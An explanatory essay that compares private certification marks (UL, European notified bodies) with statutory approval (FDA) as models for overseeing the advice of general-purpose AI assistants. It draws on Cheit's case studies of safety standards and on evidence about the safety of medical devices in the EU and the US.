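# Certification Marks and Statutory Regulation as Oversight of General-Purpose AI Advice

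## What is the difference between a certification mark and a regulator's approval?

General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that answer requests on almost any subject and whose makers do not limit them to a single use. AI advice is guidance from such a system that a person may act on, whether about health, law, money or technical work. Long before AI, private certifiers and public agencies oversaw products that buyers could not easily check. A private certifier can examine a product against a written standard and let the maker display a seal called a certification mark. A public agency can oversee the product under a statute, with power to compel makers to act, fine them or ban the product.

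A person with high blood pressure who has been prescribed a new drug might ask a general-purpose AI assistant whether it is safe with the tablets they already take. If the assistant carried a certification mark, they would know that a certifier had compared some version of the product with some standard, but they could not tell from the mark alone whether that standard covered drug interactions. If a regulator had approved the assistant, they would usually know that officials had weighed evidence for a stated use, and that the maker could not lawfully have sold the product for that use without the regulator's consent. Neither the mark nor the approval would show that the assistant's answer about these drugs is correct.

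A seal or an approval is evidence only about the product version, uses and conditions it covers, which together make up its scope. The best-known American mark belongs to UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories. According to UL (2014), the mark means that the company tested representative samples for the risk of fire, electric shock and mechanical hazards. It does not show that a coffee maker makes good coffee. A scope can also be too narrow to serve its purpose. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but leaves out the heating element.

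### Five jobs

Any system of oversight involves five jobs: writing the standard, examining the product, deciding whether it passes, monitoring it afterwards and punishing failure. Certification marks and regulators' approvals differ mostly in who does each job.

| Job | Coffee maker with a UL mark | Pacemaker sold in the EU | Pacemaker sold in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | UL and other private standards bodies | EU lawmakers, with detail from European standards bodies | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
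| Examine the product | UL | The manufacturer, then a notified body | FDA staff, sometimes with an outside panel |
| Decide | UL | The notified body | FDA |
| Watch afterwards | UL, at the factory | The manufacturer, the notified body and national authorities | The manufacturer and FDA |
| Punish failure | UL, by taking away the mark | The notified body (certificate) and national authorities (recall) | FDA and the courts |

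Certification of the coffee maker follows a fixed order, which the US workplace-safety agency OSHA set out in *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010). The laboratory tests a sample or prototype, inspects the factory, issues the certificate and then keeps returning to check that the goods on the production line are identical to what it tested. UL Solutions (2023) requires manufacturers to give its engineers unannounced and immediate access during working hours. The engineers pick samples at random and record any mismatch in a "variation notice". These checks cover the factory but not the coffee makers in people's homes. They are made under a contract that leaves the manufacturer responsible for compliance. UL can stop a firm from using the mark, but it has no government authority to fine the firm or remove its products from sale.

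The European Union's medical device regulation, as adopted in 2017, sorts devices into four risk classes by intended purpose and inherent risk. Makers of most devices in the lowest class declare their own compliance. Makers of higher-class devices need a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that an EU government designates to assess products before sale. Manufacturers may choose among the bodies designated for their product, as the European Commission explains. They may not apply to two at once, and they must disclose earlier refusals. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and Cenelec, develop the harmonised standards that add detail to the law's general requirements. For an implant in the highest class, the notified body must normally also consult an expert panel and fully justify any disagreement with it. The 2017 text limits each certificate to five years before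 reassessment. Once the device is in use, the manufacturer gathers data on it and, for the two highest classes, updates a safety report at least once a year. If a national authority finds an unacceptable risk, it can order the device off the market even if the certificate is still valid.

In the United States, FDA itself decides whether to approve a Class III medical device. This highest-risk group includes devices that support or sustain life. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the agency approves such a device only if the application contains enough sound scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. FDA has 45 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to file, and 180 days from filing to review it, according to its *PMA Review Process*. Staff examine the laboratory and clinical studies and may inspect the factory. The first device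 of its kind generally goes to an outside panel, which meets in public and makes a recommendation that FDA can reject. An approval comes with conditions, and FDA can withdraw it. FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes an approval as "in effect, a private license" to market one particular device.

FDA also keeps powers that no private certifier has. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to it, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. If a device will probably cause serious harm, FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it and, after offering a hearing, mandate a recall, though manufacturers nearly always recall the device themselves first. Criminal and civil penalties, injunctions and seizures back up these orders, and the Congressional Research Service (2014) lists them among the means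 of enforcing the US food, drug and device act.

Private certifiers also need to be checked, through a process called accreditation, though governments often call their own version something else. OSHA "recognizes" testing laboratories for a listed set of standards once it is satisfied that they are competent and independent of the manufacturers. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each laboratory must apply for renewal every five years. Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA, designates notified bodies. Its *Notified body designation and oversight* describes how the regulator then audits them, assesses the staff they send to manufacturers and reviews a share of their technical assessments. An approving agency has no accreditor and answers instead to courts, the legislature and auditors such as GAO.

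### From voluntary seal to agency approval

These arrangements lie along a line, and what changes along it is how free a maker is to go without.

Some certification marks are purely voluntary. UL runs several, including the Danish D Mark for electrical safety. A manufacturer can sell a product in Denmark without the D Mark, as long as the product meets the separate legal requirements.

Others may insist on a certification mark even when no statute requires the maker to obtain one. A retailer may refuse to stock unmarked goods, an insurer may refuse to cover them, or a building code may forbid their installation. SOC 2, an audit of how a service company protects its customers' data, became nearly compulsory this way. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that argues for certifying AI, attributes SOC 2's spread to corporate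 buyers who began to demand it from their suppliers. In the US, OSHA's rules require employers by law to use equipment approved by a recognised laboratory for most electric equipment in their workplaces. The mark on a coffee maker can therefore be voluntary in a home but mandatory in an office kitchen.

In an intermediate arrangement, the law requires the maker to go to an assessor, but a private body does the assessment, as with European notified bodies. Under direct approval, the agency itself examines the product and decides whether to approve it.

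Whether a certifier's mark is voluntary or has legal force depends on the law around it, not on what kind of organisation the certifier is. The UL group, for example, issues the voluntary D Mark and also acts as a notified body for protective equipment and some machinery parts. A mark also does not keep its legal force across borders. The CE mark, which a manufacturer puts on a product to show that it meets EU requirements, does not satisfy any US OSHA rule that requires laboratory approval.

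### Three things an examiner can certify

A certificate can cover a product, a firm's management practices, or whether the firm kept its commitments. These are easy to confuse because their badges look similar on a website.

A product certificate, such as UL's, covers a particular model tested against a particular standard. A management-system certificate covers the organisation. The examiner checks whether the firm assigns responsibility, keeps records, assesses risks and corrects mistakes in the way a standard prescribes. The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) lists the certification of products separately from the audit of a manufacturer's quality system. The international standards for certifiers also differ, with ISO/IEC 17065 applying to bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 to those that certify management systems.

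The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company could meet every requirement in it and still deliver a product of no measurable benefit to its users. They have a stake in the argument because they want a new kind of certificate, but the point follows from what a management-system standard is. The patient with two prescriptions would learn from such a certificate that the developer has a procedure for handling risks, but not how often the assistant misses a dangerous interaction.

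An audit of a firm's own promises starts instead from the firm's published policy. If a developer's policy says its assistant will direct anyone who describes chest pain to emergency services, an auditor can check whether it does. If the policy doesn't cover drug interactions, the audit won't either, so a firm that promises little can pass more easily.

Real schemes combine checks on the product with checks on the manufacturer's quality system. UL inspects both. For devices in the EU's second-lowest risk class, a notified body following the main route audits the quality system and reads the technical file of at least one representative device per category. A certificate can therefore cover devices whose files the assessor has not read.

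### The information problem

The economic case for a seal starts from buyers' inability to judge quality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply to AI the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", a model in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half the assistants on sale are careful and worth $20 a month to a user, and half are careless and worth $4. A user who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $12. If a careful assistant costs $15 a month to provide, its maker loses money at that price and either leaves the market or stops being careful, so only careless assistants worth $4 remain.

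A seal stops the spiral if only careful assistants can earn it. Users will then pay up to $20 for a sealed product, and its maker comes out ahead as long as certification costs less than $5 per user per month. If careless makers can get the seal too, it no longer helps users tell which assistants are careful.

Medical advice is probably a harder case than used cars. A car buyer finds out within months that the gearbox is bad. Someone who takes two drugs together on an assistant's advice and feels fine has learned very little about whether the advice was safe, because many dangerous combinations harm only some of the people who take them. Publishing test results could help, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that openness puts firms at a disadvantage, because a developer that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and plaintiffs, while a rival that says little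 avoids this exposure. There is also no one to verify voluntary disclosures.

A seal does much less to prevent harm to other people than harm to the person choosing the product. Buyers will pay more to protect their own flat from a coffee maker fire than to protect the neighbour's. Insurers and the authorities who write building codes partly make up for this, because they have reason to care about the whole building. The gap can be wider with a general assistant, since the user may want to do harm, and a seal showing that the assistant reliably refuses to help with poisoning would put that user off. Better information for buyers can't fix this, so the pressure has to come from a legal duty, from liability to the victims or from someone else with power over the maker.

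### Everyday harm and catastrophic harm

A dual-use capability can serve both harmless and harmful ends. For example, knowing which medicines are dangerous together protects patients but could also help a poisoner. A general assistant has many such capabilities, and they raise two problems that call for different rules.

Everyday bad advice can lead to a wrong dose, a missed filing deadline, an unsuitable pension or a badly wired socket. The user is usually honest and is usually the one who gets hurt. Each case does limited harm. There may be very many cases, but an overseer can at least learn from the reports as they accumulate. Existing laws on this kind of harm, such as those on medical devices, professional licensing and consumer protection, mostly focus on what the product is for and what it did to the customer.

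Catastrophic misuse means getting help with something like a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. The user is an adversary, the victims are strangers, and an overseer cannot wait for incident reports to accumulate before acting. Rules for this risk tend to apply to the most capable models, whatever their intended use. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for each problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that its monitoring and incident-reporting obligations cover high-risk systems and, separately, general-purpose models with systemic risk.

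The same test score can mean quite different things for accuracy and for refusals. An assistant that correctly answers 98% of questions about drug interactions might be a real improvement on what many patients have now. Refusing 98% of requests for help with a weapon is far less reassuring, because the person asking can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

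## Are private safety standards weaker than government ones?

Private safety standards are sometimes weaker than government ones, but not consistently. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Ross Cheit (1990) compared private and public American standards for the same hazard in four pairs. He judged one of the private standards too lax, one too strict and two reasonable. He judged two of the government standards too strict and two reasonable. Four cases from the 1980s can't show what private standards are usually like, but they show that private bodies can be strict and give some clues about when.

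The stringency of a standard depends on how much it requires and how strictly the certifier applies it. UL, the largest private certifier in Cheit's study, illustrates both.

### How UL writes and applies a standard

UL began as a service to fire insurers. The Chicago world's fair of 1893 had a Palace of Electricity, but hardly any safety standards for electrical equipment existed then. The city's fire underwriters hired an electrical investigator, William Merrill, to help the organisers. A year later Merrill founded a business that told insurers which electrical goods were likely to start fires. From 1901 it sold its tests directly to manufacturers, and in 1936 it became a legally independent non-profit company. By the mid-1980s it had about 3,100 employees and more than 500 published standards.

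A UL standard usually starts when a manufacturer wants to certify a product that has no standard yet. UL's engineers draft rough requirements, borrowing from standards for similar products, and refine them as they test more samples. Outsiders generally can't see these drafts, which UL calls desk standards. If enough manufacturers want certification, UL circulates the draft for comment and then publishes it.

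UL had certified woodstoves against a desk standard for more than 25 years before it circulated a "proposed" standard in January 1978. It revised the text after written comments and a two-day meeting with manufacturers, and published it as UL 1482 in 1979. Most of the changes concerned fine points of the test methods and the wording of the warning label. Cheit found that the provisions most important for safety came from the desk standard and hardly changed during the formal process.

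UL then asked the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards in the US, to recognise UL 1482 as a consensus standard. This meant polling 26 interested parties. Members of five organisations at first voted against it. Some thought particular tests too weak or too harsh, and others complained that the standard didn't address creosote, a flammable tar that builds up in chimneys. UL's staff spent more than twenty months persuading them, often by promising to look at the problem later. None of the objectors had a veto, because UL was already using the standard and would have kept using it without ANSI's approval. This is one reason why UL's standards needn't be limited to what the most reluctant manufacturer will accept.

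Many of the numbers in UL 1482 are educated guesses. To test a stove's glass door, UL swings a two-inch steel ball into it. A UL engineer told Cheit that this imitated an accidental jab with a poker, but a similar test appears in UL's standard for portable video recorders. The fire tests allow exposed walls near the stove to get at most 117°F hotter than the room. When a reviewer challenged these limits, UL could not give a specific reason for them. The stoves may be safe anyway, since UL's standards often include wide margins.

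UL tests a few samples of a product and applies the result to every unit built to the same design, a method called type testing. For a woodstove, the manufacturer chooses the stove's distance from the wall, UL burns fires in it at that distance, and a stove that passes carries the distance on its label. In the 1980s UL also inspected each factory at least four times a year, regardless of its record, which according to Cheit far exceeded any public enforcement scheme. UL had reason to keep inspecting because it earned fees from the visits and risked lawsuits if labelled products fell short. If a manufacturer failed an inspection, UL could withdraw the mark.

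### What gives a voluntary mark its force

Losing the mark hurts a manufacturer's business because others insist on it. Cheit gives examples from the 1980s. The retailer J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into its purchase orders. Gas utilities generally refused to install or service appliances not certified by the American Gas Association's laboratory. Some insurers charged a manufacturer more for product liability cover if it used a laboratory other than UL. Many cities wrote UL standards into their building codes, and nearly every state gave legal force to the National Electrical Code, which is written by a private body, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA).

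This kind of pressure can work quickly. Only about 10% of new woodstoves were certified in 1978, but around 80% were by late 1980. Cheit points to building codes and liability insurers as causes, and thinks the prospect of a federal rule may also have helped.

Codes often call for a certificate from a "nationally recognized testing laboratory". OSHA decides which laboratories qualify for most electric equipment in American workplaces, and an employer can accept any recognised laboratory's mark without investigating the laboratory itself. But recognition is a check on the laboratory, and a competent, independent laboratory can still correctly apply a weak standard.

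In its early years, OSHA adopted hundreds of private standards at once without checking them itself, including some for toilet seats and some that were practically defunct, and its reputation suffered. In *Regulatory Use of Standards*, the lawyer Philip Harter (1979) wrote that an agency can make a private standard compulsory, use it as a first draft of its own rule, treat it as advice, or decide not to regulate because the standard is good enough. He warned private standards writers that an open, consensus-based procedure would not automatically make their work fit for these purposes. People whom the agency has to protect may be missing from the committee, or the committee may discuss a risk at length and then settle it by criteria that differ from the agency's. An agency that decides not to regulate because of a private standard also needs to know whether the industry will follow it.

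### Four pairs of standards

Cheit called a standard reasonable if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and that its costs did not greatly exceed them. "Too strict" therefore means too costly for what the standard achieved, so even a rule with minimal requirements can be too strict.

| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard | Which demanded more? | Cheit's verdict |
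|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain elevator explosions | NFPA 61B | OSHA rule, 1987 | Government, on dust | Private too lax, government reasonable |
| Aircraft cabin fires | NFPA 408, revised 1984 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, 1985 | Private, on extinguishers | Both too strict |
| Woodstove fires | UL 1482, 1979 | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) labelling rule | Private, on almost everything | Private reasonable, government too strict |
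| Fumes and burns from gas space heaters | ANSI Z21.11.2 | CPSC rule | Government on fumes, private on the rest | Both reasonable |

**Grain elevators.** Grain dust explodes when a dense cloud of it meets a spark. The first blast is often small, but it shakes dust off floors and rafters, and this dust feeds much larger explosions. A layer a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to carry the flame. Operators can try to prevent sparks, remove the dust, or do both.

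NFPA wrote its standard through a committee of about two dozen members, the largest group from insurance companies. Some technical provisions were strict, such as the requirement that electrical equipment pass tests in denser dust than it would normally meet. On dust removal, however, the standard required only that operators remove dust "concurrently with operations", and committee members laughed when pressed to explain the phrase. Most of the standard applied only to new buildings, although older ones were more dangerous. The committee said it set no numerical limit on dust because science couldn't supply one. Cheit did not believe this, because Continental Grain, whose representative chaired the committee, had a limit of an eighth of an inch in its in-house rules. He thought the members were more worried about lawsuits, in which a specific limit could be used against any operator who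 had exceeded it.

In one week of December 1977, five grain elevator explosions killed 59 people. OSHA had no standard of its own, so it issued citations to operators based partly on NFPA's, and lost almost every appeal. It then took ten years to write a rule, which required operators to act when dust in three critical areas reached an eighth of an inch. OSHA's consultants estimated the annual cost at $113 million, and the industry estimated it at $240 million. Cheit put the benefits at between $143 million and $286 million. A court upheld the rest of the rule but told OSHA to reconsider whether the industry could afford the dust limit.

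For fire extinguishers in aircraft cabins, the private standard was stricter than the government's. NFPA's 1984 revision more than doubled the number required on large aircraft and required one within thirty feet of every passenger. It also required some extinguishers to contain Halon, which is more effective than the carbon dioxide that many airlines had used. Fire safety engineers dominated the committee and chose the numbers by rule of thumb, erring on the side of safety. Cheit found no sign that anyone had objected to the cost.

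The FAA acted after a fire on an Air Canada flight killed 23 people in June 1983. Congress wanted a rule quickly, and the agency finished it less than ten months after proposing it. The rule required smoke detectors in lavatories, built-in extinguishers in lavatory waste bins and at least two Halon extinguishers on every plane. The official drafting the rule did not know about the NFPA standard until NFPA wrote in to suggest it. The agency calculated that the rule's benefits would be 3.1 times its costs. It assumed two catastrophic cabin fires every ten years, but the Air Canada fire was the first recorded in-flight cabin fire in the United States to cause any deaths.

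Neither body required a flexible hose, which may have been the best improvement available. One airline's tests suggested that it could make an extinguisher almost ten times as effective. FAA staff didn't want to reopen their rule. NFPA went no further than recommending the hose because its standard relied on UL's general standard for extinguishers, and UL thought the aviation market too small to justify a special one. NFPA's strictness also had little consequence for NFPA itself, since Cheit found no evidence that American airlines or aircraft makers used its standard.

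UL tested woodstoves for structure, stability and the heat they gave off, while CPSC regulated only their labels and instructions. CPSC issued its final rule about five years after a salesman's letter of complaint. By then, UL had changed its own labels to match the proposed rule in all but minor respects. CPSC calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced fires by 7%, but one of its staff thought such campaigns usually achieve about 2% at most. At most about 70% of stoves complied with the federal rule, fewer than complied with UL's voluntary standard.

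Neither standard dealt with creosote, which accounted for about 60% of woodstove fires. UL considered chimney cleaning the owner's job, and one of its engineers said UL would develop a test if the industry requested and paid for one. CPSC had lost several court cases over earlier rules and preferred a label to a technical standard it would have to defend.

Gas space heaters release their fumes into the room, and if it is badly ventilated, the carbon monoxide can kill a sleeping person. A committee run by the American Gas Association's laboratory wrote the private standard. Between 1960 and 1980 the committee added requirements for automatic ignition, better shielding and lower surface temperatures, and the average price of a heater rose from about $50 to about $180. But it would not require a fairly cheap sensor that shuts the heater off when oxygen runs low, although European heaters had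 used one since 1961. Several members blamed carbon monoxide poisoning on customers for not opening a window. They also feared that courts would blame the manufacturer if a sensor failed.

CPSC first planned to ban the heaters. When it learned of the sensor, it adopted almost all of the committee's technical requirements and set a date by which new heaters had to include the sensor. The sensor became standard equipment, and CPSC later revoked its rule and left the matter to the private standard. Cheit thought CPSC's rule was probably the best of the four government standards, though nobody knows how many lives it saved. CPSC's estimate of seventy carbon monoxide deaths a year had no clear source.

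### What each side was good at

Cheit concluded that private bodies had more technical know-how, while government was better placed to survey real-world experience and sponsor research. Work on creosote from wood stoves illustrates the difference. UL tested stoves with very dry wood in very hot fires, and its engineers never managed to produce any creosote. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, kept stoves burning for months, then measured the creosote and the chimney fires it caused. UL had little reason to pay for such work, since its stove standard, UL 1482, brought in the same fees without it.

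Government's advantage over private certifiers in collecting safety data was often unrealized. The Consumer Product Safety Commission based its injury estimates on reports from 71 hospital emergency rooms, so it missed most house fires in which nobody was hurt. Its product codes also did not separate unvented gas heaters from other kinds. Still, an agency could pay for better data on products from every manufacturer, while certifiers had little reason to.

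UL and the gas laboratory also usually assumed that customers would follow the instructions, whereas CPSC wanted to protect people who didn't. The private view came partly from engineers' professional ethics, but misuse is also hard to test for. Kerosene heaters, for example, can flare up if someone puts petrol in the fuel. A laboratory testing for this would have to decide how much petrol to add, and Cheit points out that no amount is obviously right, because a trace would represent what is left in an old petrol can, while enough petrol would make every heater fail. Certifiers also have a financial reason not to reject a whole class of product, because they would lose the testing fees. When Cheit asked UL officials, several could name only an electronic bucking bronco as a product they would refuse to test.

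Private bodies also tended to start early and keep revising their standards, while agencies tended to write one rule after a disaster and then leave it unchanged.

### How much can four cases show?

Cheit did his fieldwork in 1984 and 1985, mostly through 72 interviews. He needed hazards covered by both government and private standards, which were rare because agencies had written so few. CPSC had 21 active standards in 1984, many inherited from older laws. He deliberately chose private organisations with the best reputations and meant to exclude trade associations, which he considered the most suspect, although the gas laboratory belonged to one. His cases are therefore better evidence of what private standard-setting can achieve than of what it usually achieves.

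They also overstate how strict private bodies would be if left alone. UL rewrote its labels because CPSC was watching, and the gas committee made many of its improvements while federal agencies were considering action. Cheit credits government with these changes. The threat of regulation probably explains some of the strictness, but it can't explain all of it, since all four private standards existed before the government's.

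A bigger weakness is that Cheit mostly compared the texts of standards. No database of fires recorded whether the stove involved was certified, so nobody could tell whether certified stoves were safer. A strict standard is much better evidence of what a certifier requires than of what happens in people's homes.

### When certifiers compete

UL faced little competition over the content of its standards. In 1981 it had only about 28% of the market for certifying woodstoves, but its rivals also tested to UL's own standard, UL 1482. They could charge less, partly because they did not have to pay for writing standards. Government studies found that some laboratories applied the standard far less strictly than others.

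Competition between private laboratories can push safety standards up or down, depending on whether anyone who matters to the manufacturer can tell the laboratories' marks apart. Suppose that passing a strict laboratory's test adds $30 to the cost of making a stove, and that passing a lenient one's adds nothing. If shops, building inspectors and insurers treat the two marks alike, the manufacturer saves $30 by going to the lenient laboratory, and the strict one loses business until it relaxes its test. If an insurer charges $40 more per stove for the lenient mark, the strict laboratory is $10 cheaper overall. Competition could even favour strictness for an unknown manufacturer, whose customers need more convincing than a famous brand's do.

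Firms can also benefit from shopping around even if no laboratory is deliberately lenient. If each of four laboratories has an independent 30% chance of passing a borderline product, a manufacturer who tries all four has a 76% chance of getting at least one certificate. For medical devices, the EU guards against this with rules on simultaneous applications and earlier refusals.

Competition also discourages research. According to Cheit, a laboratory with a monopoly can invest in better standards without worrying that rivals will use the results for free. UL had this protection for many products, though not for woodstoves. The American system limited the damage from competition by having many laboratories test to one shared standard. If AI certifiers each wrote their own standards, a developer could shop for a lenient standard as well as a lenient examiner.

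### What makes a private standard strict?

UL now has a standard for AI products, UL 3115, but its record with stoves and wiring is a guide to general assistants only if the conditions behind that record also apply to them. Four conditions seem to help: hazards that a laboratory can measure, recurring losses, insurers who have to pay for those losses, and a product that stays the same after the test. None of them guarantees a strict standard. NFPA refused to set a limit for grain dust, for example, even though an inspector can measure it with a ruler.

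A general assistant partly meets the first condition. Pharmacists agree on many dangerous drug combinations, so a laboratory can ask the assistant about them and count its errors. It is much harder to measure whether a long conversation about someone's pension left them worse off. Even for stoves, the tests that were cheapest and easiest to repeat had the least to do with how people used the stoves.

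Losses from bad advice probably recur often, given how many people use assistants, but they are hard to trace. A fire brigade can usually see that a fire started at the stove, but a hospital treating someone who took the wrong dose may never learn that an assistant suggested it. The developer may have the conversation but doesn't see the hospital record. This matters because UL usually rejected proposals for stricter requirements that lacked field evidence.

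UL existed because of insurers, and they later pressed it to improve its standard for metal chimneys. But insurers were also the largest group on the grain elevator committee, which wrote the only one of the eight standards that Cheit judged too lax. The biggest grain companies insured themselves, and only two insurers still covered elevators. A seat on the committee seems to matter less than being able to refuse cover or raise its price. With AI advice, the loss often falls first on the user or the user's health insurer, and neither has much power over the developer. The developer's liability insurer would have more power if courts made developers pay for these losses.

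A general assistant differs from a stove most in how easily it can change after testing. A stove's cast iron stays as thick as it was on the day of the test, but a developer can change an assistant's model, instructions or tools overnight, and four visits a year would miss most of these changes. However, every copy of a software version can be identical, so an examiner could confirm that the tested version is still in use far more easily than UL could check a production line. This would be possible only if the developer gave the examiner access and reported every change.

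The four pairs also suggest that private bodies were strictest when an engineer could fix the problem by adding a part to the product, and weakest when the remedy involved the customer's behaviour or the way a company ran its business. Some faults in AI advice, such as a missing warning about two particular drugs, can be fixed by a similar addition, but many cannot, because what an assistant says depends on what the user tells it and leaves out. For deliberate misuse, a private certifier would have to decide how much misuse a product should withstand, which UL avoided doing with kerosene heaters, and it would have to account for users who change their methods when one fails.

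## How have Europe's private device assessors performed against the US Food and Drug Administration?

Europe's notified bodies have let high-risk medical devices onto the market sooner than the FDA has, usually on less clinical evidence, and devices that reached Europe first went on to have more safety alerts and recalls. It is much less clear that private assessment caused these differences, because the legal standards also differed. For most of the period studied, EU law required a high-risk device to be safe and to perform as its maker intended, whereas US law also required evidence that it was effective.

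### One stent, two systems

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. The US and the EU both put stents in their highest-risk class. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared how stents reached patients in the US and five European countries between 2004 and 2013, when a 1993 directive still governed devices in the EU.

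In Europe, a manufacturer with a new stent first chose a notified body. There were more than seventy, and it could use any that covered stents. The manufacturer signed a contract with the notified body and paid its fees. The notified body checked the engineering and manufacturing documents, which were much like the ones the FDA asks for, and the clinical evidence, which could come from a fairly small and simple trial. Once the notified body had issued a certificate, the manufacturer could sell the stent in every member state.

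In the US, the manufacturer also paid a fee but could not choose its assessor. The FDA strongly influenced the trial's design, including its size, length and which outcomes counted. For a stent, these outcomes usually included deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures on the same stretch of artery. By one industry estimate, such a trial cost $1.6 million a month to run.

| Stents, 2004–2013 | US | EU |
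|---|---|---|
| Share with a published trial before going on sale | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |

The number of patients matters most for rare complications. Suppose a stent causes a dangerous clot in one patient in 500. If 280 people receive it in a trial, there is about a 57% chance that none of them gets the clot. If 1,313 people receive it, that chance falls to about 7%. Trials often give some patients an older stent for comparison, which leaves fewer patients with the new one, so both trials would be somewhat more likely to miss the clots than these figures suggest.

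The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each premarket approval. Europe's notified bodies did not have to do this under the 1993 directive. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) quotes an email in which a notified body described itself as working on the manufacturer's behalf and treated the clinical data as commercially sensitive. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, wanted to compare the European and American evidence for 27 newly certified heart devices. They couldn't get the notified bodies' evidence, so they used Austrian assessments of whether the health system should pay for the devices. Only seven of the 27 also had FDA approval, and US approval lagged Europe's by three to seven years.

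Manufacturers disclosed little more. A 2012 systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, describes Heneghan and colleagues' British study of withdrawn and recalled devices. They asked the makers of 192 devices which body had approved each one and on what clinical data, and four manufacturers answered.

If a stent turned out to be dangerous, the notified body could withdraw its certificate, but only a national authority could order the stent off the market. That authority had usually not examined the stent before it went on sale. One such authority told Cohen (2011), a journalist at the medical journal BMJ, that it regulated through incident reports, which she took to mean that government regulation really started once devices were on sale. In the US, the FDA both approved the stent and could order its recall.

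### The lighter American route

Many American devices never go through FDA's premarket approval, so it would be unfair to compare notified bodies only with that process. Under a route called 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are usually enough, and a straightforward application can succeed within months.

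The route is mainly for medium-risk devices, but for decades FDA also used it for some high-risk (Class III) types that were already on sale when Congress passed the device law in 1976. GAO reported in 2009 that FDA had cleared 228 of 342 Class III applications this way over five years.

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on back to one that no one tested in a trial. If each new device fails 3% more often than its predicate, and FDA treats the two as equivalent each time, the tenth successor fails 34% more often than the original. A general assistant could get worse in the same way if an overseer compared each new version only with the last one. According to *From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 commentary on device surveillance, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, called for an end to 510(k) because the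 pathway could not assure safety and effectiveness, but FDA kept it.

Premarket approval also has a shortcut. The maker of an approved device can apply for a supplement covering a modified version, often without a new clinical trial.

### Devices that reached Europe first

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known comparison of safety records. The researchers used press releases and other announcements to find 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that obtained Europe's CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They then searched American and European databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

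The US had also approved 206 of the devices (67%), of which 129 had reached Europe first and 77 had reached the US first. Another 103 had no US approval and were also counted as "EU first", bringing that group to 232 devices. Sixty-two of the EU-first devices (27%) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the US-first devices (14%). After adjusting for device type, regulatory route, company size and time, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high in the EU-first group. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, partly because so few US-first devices had an alert or recall. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

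The study also found that journals had published main trial results for only 49% of the 75 devices that counted as major innovations. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a publication rate of 7% one year after approval and 37% after five years. Most of the 309 devices had approval in both Europe and the US, so the low publication rate isn't only a European failing.

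Several things other than the use of private assessors could have produced the 2.9. One is that manufacturers often launched in Europe at an earlier stage of development. If a maker sells a first version there, finds a fault and fixes it before applying to the FDA, the alert is attributed to the European launch, while American patients get the improved device. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. Whichever system admits devices first will therefore tend to look worse, which may explain some of the difference.

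The number of alerts also depends on how hard people look for faults and how readily they report them. In Heneghan's British data, manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices can't have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of that rise probably came from better reporting.

The study also provides little evidence about FDA's large trials in particular, because most of the devices approved in both places went through lighter routes in the US. Only 21% had gone through a new premarket approval, while 37% had used a supplement and 40% the 510(k) route. Devices on the 510(k) route typically reached the US only a month after Europe, whereas those needing a new premarket approval took about three years longer.

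I still think the result counts against the European system of the time, because the gap is large and thinner evidence is a plausible reason for it. But nobody has observed private assessors applying FDA's standard, or FDA applying Europe's, so we can't tell from the data how much of the gap is due to the assessors and how much to the standard.

Five years earlier, a study funded by AdvaMed, the American device manufacturers' association, had found no difference between the EU and the US in recalls of devices sold in both. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, conducted the study using recalls from 2005 to 2009. According to the 2012 systematic review, it was not peer reviewed. The study's design is a bigger problem than its funding. When a device sold in both places turns out to be faulty, its maker will usually recall it in both. The comparison also left out the devices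 that FDA had kept off the market, where a stricter regulator would make the most difference.

The FDA replied by citing 12 devices that Europe had approved but the FDA had not. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. The FDA chose these cases itself, so they show that its caution sometimes protected Americans, but not how often, or how many people went without a useful device in the meantime.

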